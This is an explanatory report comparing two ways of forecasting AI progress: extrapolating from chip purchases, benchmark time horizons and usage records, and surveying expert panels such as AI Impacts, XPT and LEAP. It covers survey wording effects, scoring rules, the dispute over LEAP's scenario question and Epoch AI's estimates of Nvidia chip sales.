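# Forecasting AI Capability from Hardware Purchases and Usage Records Compared with Expert Panels

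## What is forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, how widely people will use them, or how much revenue they will generate. Some forecasters rely on an expert panel, a selected group of people who give numerical forecasts once or repeatedly. Others rely on "transaction-like data", the records that people and companies leave when they buy, build or use something, such as chip sales, customer spending and usage logs.

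The two approaches can lead to very different numbers. Suppose someone asks in spring 2026 what the longest task AI will be able to complete two years later is, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked a panel nearly this question. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, who are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Panellists named the year in which an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. These answers imply that in spring 2028, AI models would reach 80% success on tasks of about eight hours according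 to the superforecasters, but only on shorter tasks according to the experts.

A forecaster who works from data would use trend extrapolation, which continues a past growth rate from the latest measurement. The measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. When the survey opened, the longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from October 2025, reports that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every four months since 2024. Two years hold about 3.4 doublings at the slower pace and six at the faster one, so 1.5 hours grows to 16 hours (two working days) or 96 hours (nearly two and a half working weeks). The forecaster still has to choose which stretch of the past to continue, and here that choice changes the forecast by a factor of six.

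The methods can agree over short spans. The experts' median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours also gives 3.4. But the same trend would pass eight hours in September 2027, well before 2030, when the experts expected it. Together, the experts' medians imply a marked slowdown that does not appear in past measurements.

### The chain from spending to capability

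Capability means what an AI system can do under test conditions. Most records cover steps before or after those tests. Companies spend money on data centres, chip makers deliver chips, and developers use some of the chips' computation to train models. Evaluators then test the models, customers use them, and the revenue helps pay for more chips.

| Stage | Typical record | What an outsider observes or infers |
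|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Company accounts | Observes totals; often infers the share that goes to AI |
| Chips delivered | Chip makers' sales revenue | Infers unit numbers from revenue and prices |
| Compute run | Developers' internal logs | Infers it from chips, running time and efficiency |
| Models trained | Release announcements | Observes released models; usually infers the computation behind them |
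| Capability measured | Test scores | Observes scores; infers ability beyond the test |
| Systems used | Usage logs | Observes whatever companies choose to publish |
| Revenue earned | Filings and press reports | Observes it, with a delay |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the processing power, hardware and computational capacity needed to develop and run AI. People also use the word for the total computation done, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

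Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, the training run takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 30% it takes about 2.6 × 10^25. An outsider with an exact count of the developer's chips would still have to estimate the percentage, the number of days, and how many of the chips were training the model rather than running experiments or serving customers, all of which the developer knows.

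Predicting capability from compute is harder still, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, and chip counts don't reflect those methods. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless think hardware data has predictive value. They argue that compute trends follow from hardware economics and that scaling laws, the fitted relations between a model's training compute and its performance, have so far been regular.

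### Capability, usage and economic impact

Usage is how much people run AI systems, and economic impact is how that use changes revenue, output or employment. Sarma and colleagues draw a similar line between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Forecasts can differ greatly depending on the target. In a large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

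Usage records can understate AI capability when a developer keeps a model for internal use. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the building of better AI) reports that the data included test scores for three internal models better than any that the public had seen. Those three models had no public usage or sales.

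Usage can also rise when the limit of what AI can do hasn't changed, as it would if an airline handed a million routine customer queries a day to a small, inexpensive model. Even among people who use the strongest systems, spending grows at a different rate from success on tasks, so a forecaster could not work out the success rate from spending alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the agents completed on their own took seven months to double, from 23% in March to 46% in October.

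### The time horizon

This report uses two measures of capability. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it because scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, had no clear real-world meaning.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs an AI agent six times on each task. Then it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, which one can write as

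P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half. If k is 1 and h is four hours, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of one hour. Quoted horizons therefore mean little without their success rate.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines a 50% horizon is an average, and rates on individual tasks near the horizon can differ widely. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third.

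The time horizon's main omission is the messiness of ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR timed on these tasks lacked the background knowledge of someone already on the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the tasks involve no other agents and seldom penalize mistakes, and he objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample. He concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about the automation of work. That conclusion is too strong for the trend, because METR found similar exponential growth in other domains. But the length of the horizon differed between domains, so a horizon measured in hours of software work does not carry over to other jobs.

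Horizon estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer, but it had human timings for only five of those 31. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, few are left to set an upper limit on its horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) cites the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Analysis choices also affect the estimates more as models solve more of the suite. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

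In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best models reached tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

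### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI takes another route. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Single benchmarks wear out quickly: models score near zero, then within a year or two near 100%, and at either end the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

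score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all known scores at once, in their case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

If α is 1, a model that scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has a capability of 1, and a model that scores 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 3 has a capability of 2. The second model ranks higher even though the two have no benchmark in common. They can be compared because other models have scores on both benchmarks, which puts the benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because its zero point is arbitrary. The published ECI uses different units from the paper.

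On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability, C, into a time horizon, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 in the capability score changes the horizon by about 45%. For the published index, Naam cites a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points or so. He doubts that either measure describes real work, and argues that horizons on actual tasks inside AI companies are far shorter.

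Ho and colleagues assume that capability can be measured on a single scale, which they concede is false. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. The index does not show this unevenness, and it leaves out any skill that no benchmark tests. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

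### Checking a forecast

Organisers check a forecast through resolution, which means determining the question's actual outcome under rules they fixed beforehand. Those rules do not always give a clear answer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April and the question was never answered. For a benchmark of machine-learning problems, the organisers had to settle the outcome with a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, while newer models had no score.

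OpenAI did raise its ratings in the three other areas that the survey covered. The median forecasts that it would do so were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. The three forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to rank anybody, but one confident miss can make the average worse than this even when the other two forecasts are decent.

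A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes many events. With only ten forecasts of 70%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a more than 90% chance of seeing anywhere from five to nine of the events occur. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Calibration is also not enough on its own, because equally calibrated forecasters can differ in accuracy. Among events that happen half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One who says 90% or 10%, and is right nine times out of ten, is equally calibrated but scores 0.09.

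### The case for records and the case for panels

People who favour records point out that a company that orders too many chips loses money, whereas a panellist who is wrong loses little. An order still reflects the buyer's expectations, but Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an informed bet by actors with "skin in the game". Usage logs and invoices record activity rather than opinions, so they don't depend on how a question is worded. In surveys, Sarma and colleagues note, framing can shift the estimated date of the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. Records also accumulate without a panel, and others can repeat the calculation. Naam wants forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that companies have begun to publish data on how AI performs in their own work.

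Panels are useful where there are no records to extrapolate, and some of the most consequential questions concern events that have never happened. Panellists can also weigh reasons for a trend to break, such as a new law or a shortage of chips, whereas Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No purchase or usage record measures that, so the institute made the outcome depend on a panel too. It asked whether, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists.

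## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

The organiser of a forecasting panel has to decide whom to invite, how to word the question, what form the answers should take, and how to combine them. Any of these choices can change the forecast, sometimes by decades.

### Three panels

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's 2023 survey. The group collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and respondents could claim $50 or have the same amount go to charity. The payment didn't depend on the quality of their forecasts. To keep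 the survey short, each person saw only a random selection of the questions.

AI Impacts ran very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. It ran another in 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods appeared in October 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute built a much smaller panel for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively.

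The groups still disagreed widely after the arguments. Grace and colleagues cite median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 experts on existential risk in general. Superforecasters made up more than half of the participants, so a single median would mostly have reflected their view.

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

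| | AI Impacts, 2023 | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,778 authors of AI research | 169 superforecasters and specialists | In wave 2: 277 experts, 58 superforecasters, 1,022 members of the public |
| Format | One questionnaire | Several months of forecasts and arguments | Monthly surveys of one panel |
| Reward | $50 for taking part | For accuracy and persuasion | For accuracy, where the institute can check the outcome |
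| Main use | Opinion across a research field | Disagreement between kinds of forecaster | Changes of mind over time |

Some organisers use the Delphi method, in which panellists see one another's reasoning and revise their answers anonymously. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that MIT researchers ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Feedback can fill gaps in what panellists know, but it also makes their answers less independent. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had answered separately.

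### From individual answers to one forecast

For each milestone, AI Impacts asked respondents for three points on a probability curve. Half of them named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats produced different average results, even though they describe the same kind of curve and respondents were assigned to them at random. For machines that outperform people at every task, those who named years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities reached it after 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, which would have given 2040 and 2057 separately.

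Grace and colleagues first discarded about 8% of the answers about milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or because someone had given a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They entered answers of "never" as 100 million years. Then they fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. They averaged all the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

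Averaging the curves can give a different date from taking the median answer. Suppose three people give a 50% chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 200 years. The median is 20 years. But if each person's curve has the simplest gamma shape, in which the chance of arrival is the same each year until it happens, the average curve takes about 25 years to reach 50%. Most of LEAP's headline figures are medians of individual answers, so its dates and those of AI Impacts would differ somewhat even if the same people had answered the same question.

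Reporting a single year also hides how uncertain the panel is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead. Its combined forecast from the survey gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

A wide average curve may mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts disagree. Statisticians separate the two with the law of total variance:

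total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose half of a panel is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and the other half is certain it will arrive in 2070. All the variance is then between experts. If every panellist instead gives 2030 and 2070 a 50% chance each, the average curve is the same, but all the variance is within experts. At least half of the first panel must be wrong, and evidence might show which half, while members of the second panel agree that nobody knows which year is right.

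LEAP's answers contain both kinds of variation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the late 2025 survey, reports forecasts of top AI companies' value per employee in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, a wide range for a date about a year away. On a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best model to score 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

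A large sample doesn't reduce either kind. The confidence band around AI Impacts' average curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of respondents and note that predictions had not converged.

### Every task or every occupation

The largest wording effect in the AI Impacts survey is a 69-year difference between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. The survey asked 1,714 people when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers gave a date of 2047. The date was 2116 for the 774 people asked when this would be true of every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

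An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do everything a surgeon or a truck driver does. On that reading, the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date, yet it is 69 years later. Coordinating the tasks in a job is also a task, and it is hard to see why machines would need another 69 years to do it. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

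Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they name two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job may have led them to choose later dates for the whole economy.

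The survey also allows a rougher estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the direct forecast for all tasks (24 years) than to the one for all occupations (93 years). It is weak support for the tasks forecast, though, because human-level performance in one research area is much less than human-level performance at everything.

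Wording can matter even more when probabilities are tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percent, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed, but Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to researchers.

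AI Impacts addresses wording effects by asking about the same thing in several ways and publishing all the results. This reveals how much the answers vary with wording, but readers can't tell from them which wording comes closest to what people believe. Comparisons over time are more reliable because a bias that stays constant cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, with the same wording, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Even if neither date is reliable, respondents had clearly come to expect faster progress.

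### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

In wave 8 of its survey, run in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a date of 2047.

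According to the institute's summary, experts expect AGI by 2050, but this omits the condition attached to that forecast. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until about 2057. These dates are for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after the system itself.

Wave 8 was also the first to repeat a question from wave 1. In summer 2025, wave 1 asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to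 7.25.

Although the mean shifted only slightly, 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The other 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts also moved closer to agreement, with the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome growing from 38% to 53%.

In Wave 10, run in June and July 2026, experts forecast what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth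 of 10% or more.

Conditional questions like these separate panellists' views on how AI will progress from their views on how that progress would affect the world, so two people who disagree about how likely rapid progress is can still agree on its consequences. But nobody can score the forecasts for a scenario that doesn't happen.

### The dispute over three scenarios

A question in LEAP's first wave led to a public correction. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked the panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose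 each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

Experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

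The difference can be large. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* works through examples of this kind. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The panellist would then expect 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Someone with the same view of the panel who answered that 23% would choose "rapid" would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance.

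The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the mean outcome, here 36%. If it penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

Many panellists probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. The institute's original report correctly described the answers of any panellists who gave their own probability of rapid progress. But nobody knows how many did so, and rewording the report cannot establish what the panellists meant.

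By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both the white paper and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now report that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger of the institute added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

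titotal accepts the need for questions that the institute can score, but wants it to ask for the probability of each scenario as well. That seems right. A prediction that half the panel will choose "rapid" may come from someone who sees even odds of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

Bouchard also criticised the scenarios because none describes stagnation. Panellists who take the slow scenario as the minimum may therefore raise their expectations, an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or option just seen. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "slow" was also the best match for anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

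Bouchard called the slow scenario extremely aggressive. For software, that judgement now looks wrong, because by November 2026 the best models had reached test tasks that take a person about a work week. But even realistic scenarios could have influenced the panel's answers. To measure the effect, the institute would have to give a random part of the panel a set of scenarios that starts with slower progress.

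In February 2026 the institute published superforecasters' views on when AI would beat its forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects the institute's description of those views as "bullish" and argues that the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

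### Who answers

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond to its survey. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results misrepresent the field, however well the questions are worded.

AI Impacts tried to get answers from as many kinds of researcher as possible. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join or refuse. It sent at least four reminders. Before the main survey, it also tested the $50 reward on a small group, which responded at a much higher rate than an unpaid group, so it offered the reward to everyone. The survey's response rate was 15%, which is low enough that the results could still be quite biased. According to AI Impacts, a 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

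Comparing respondents with non-respondents is a better check. Grace and colleagues did this using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Differences in response rates between groups affect the forecast only if the groups disagree. Respondents who had studied in Asia, about 39% of those who answered the question, expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the others did. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the field was about 46%, and correcting for this would move the date less than a year earlier. The two answer formats produced dates 17 years apart, which is a much larger difference.

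Demographic checks can't detect whether people skipped a survey because of their opinions, but AI Impacts has some indirect evidence on this. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so activists on the subject cannot have dominated the survey. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not result from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, which AI Impacts did not check in the same way.

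Selection by employer may matter most for capability forecasts, because people inside AI companies can see models and test results that others cannot. Only 57 of the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave worked in industry, and not all of those would have had such access. LEAP's white paper contrasts the panel's forecasts with those of AI company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. These leaders know more about their own systems than most panellists do, but they also have products to sell and investors to attract. No sampling method can determine how much weight their forecasts should get. LEAP partly addresses this problem by publishing results by group. Experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress.

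Panels that run for years also lose members. Wave 2 had 335 experts and superforecasters, while the comparison of waves 1 and 8 covers 264. That comparison includes only people who answered both times, so newcomers can't create a false trend, but it doesn't show whether those who dropped out would have changed their minds in the same way.

### Baselines and slow updating

In several LEAP forecasts, panellists predicted values close to current ones. In late 2025 about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies had a year of experience or less. The median expert expected the share to stay near that level through 2040, although it had been 15% as recently as 2023. In wave 8, experts, superforecasters and the public all gave median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, compared with a baseline of 1.5 hours, but they differed by nine years on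 when the horizon would reach eight hours.

The shared baseline may have made the short-range answers more alike. But agreement is also easier over eight months than over several years, and a forecaster who expects little change has good reason to stay near the current value. Showing random groups of panellists different baselines, or none, could separate these explanations. The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard said the institute was running tests on framing and would publish them later.

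Forecasters may also be slow to update when the evidence changes, and surveys that draw a new sample each time are a poor way to detect this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. As a group, these repeat respondents moved their date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. Comparing separate samples would have missed this shift, because researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave a date of 2060, close to the 2016 survey's result.

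Expert forecasts can also shift abruptly. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The expansion from two publication venues to six doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the original two gave nearly the same date as the rest. Dates for 32 specific tasks moved much less, by an average of one year. Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, despite the progress in between.

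A forecast that hardly moves can still be a good one, since someone who already expected rapid progress has no reason to revise when it arrives. Forecasters who update too slowly make repeated errors in one direction, and there are signs of such errors. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best score on the hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030, and a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

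Frequent surveys help only if organisers repeat the same questions. LEAP runs a survey every month, but most waves cover new topics, and nine months passed before it repeated the question about AI's impact. Even a single survey can go out of date while it is open. On 8 May 2026, three days before wave 8 closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was twice the baseline from 18 days earlier and only about 20 minutes short of the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

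## How AI chip purchases are estimated

Chip makers publish their revenue, but most don't publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates these numbers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. All other designers together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60%, so its accounts matter most to the estimates.

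### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts with the "Compute" line in Nvidia's quarterly results, which covers processors and servers but not networking equipment such as cables and switches. In the year to January 2025, Compute made up $102.3 billion of Nvidia's $115.3 billion in data-centre revenue. A little of the Compute revenue came from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95–99% of it as hardware sales.

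The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip generation. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives describe the mix when they present results. Most of the revenue came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200 chips) in 2023 and 2024, and from its successor, Blackwell, in 2025. Nvidia put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter ending in January 2025, and at nearly 70% of Compute revenue for the next quarter.

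Dividing each generation's revenue by an average price gives an estimate of the number of chips sold. Nvidia publishes no price list, so the prices come from press reports, analysts and remarks by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. For the first Blackwell chips, they range from $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 per chip, the $11 billion in revenue corresponds to about 300,000 chips, and the full price range gives 262,000 to 333,000.

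The last step converts the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares peak speeds for operations on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that developers now use widely to run and train models. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 300,000 of them make 750,000 H100-equivalents. The whole calculation is

H100-equivalents = Compute revenue × hardware share × generation's share ÷ price per chip × speed relative to an H100

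Most of these inputs are uncertain, so the model uses a range for each one. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the result. The published interval covers the middle 90% of the results. A typical interval runs from about a third below the median to half above it, though Nvidia's are narrower. For Nvidia's B300, a faster Blackwell chip, Epoch AI estimated sales of 541,000 in the third quarter of 2025, with an interval from 461,000 to 638,000.

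### Checking the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model attributes more revenue to them, about $126 billion. At $30,000 per chip, that revenue implies 4.2 million chips, which is close to Huang's count. At his average price of $25,000, it implies 5 million, too large a gap to be explained by rounding. The model's revenue figure therefore can't be reconciled with both his chip count and his price.

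Huang's figures may be heavily rounded. Some of the $126 billion may also be for other chips, such as the cheaper L40, which the calculation leaves out.

Bundled servers are another possible cause. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and according to one cost estimate, an eight-chip H100 server is priced 38% above its chips alone. Dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore gives too high a count. The effect on the total is probably much smaller than 38%, because most buyers get their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro. One estimate from 2023 implies that parts other than chips made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The model accounts for these parts by using somewhat higher chip prices rather than a separate term.

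The published model gives a total of 4.3 million Hopper chips, within 8% of Huang's figure. This agreement isn't an independent test of the model's price assumptions, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to help set them. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its code had been using higher prices than intended. Correcting the error pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started.

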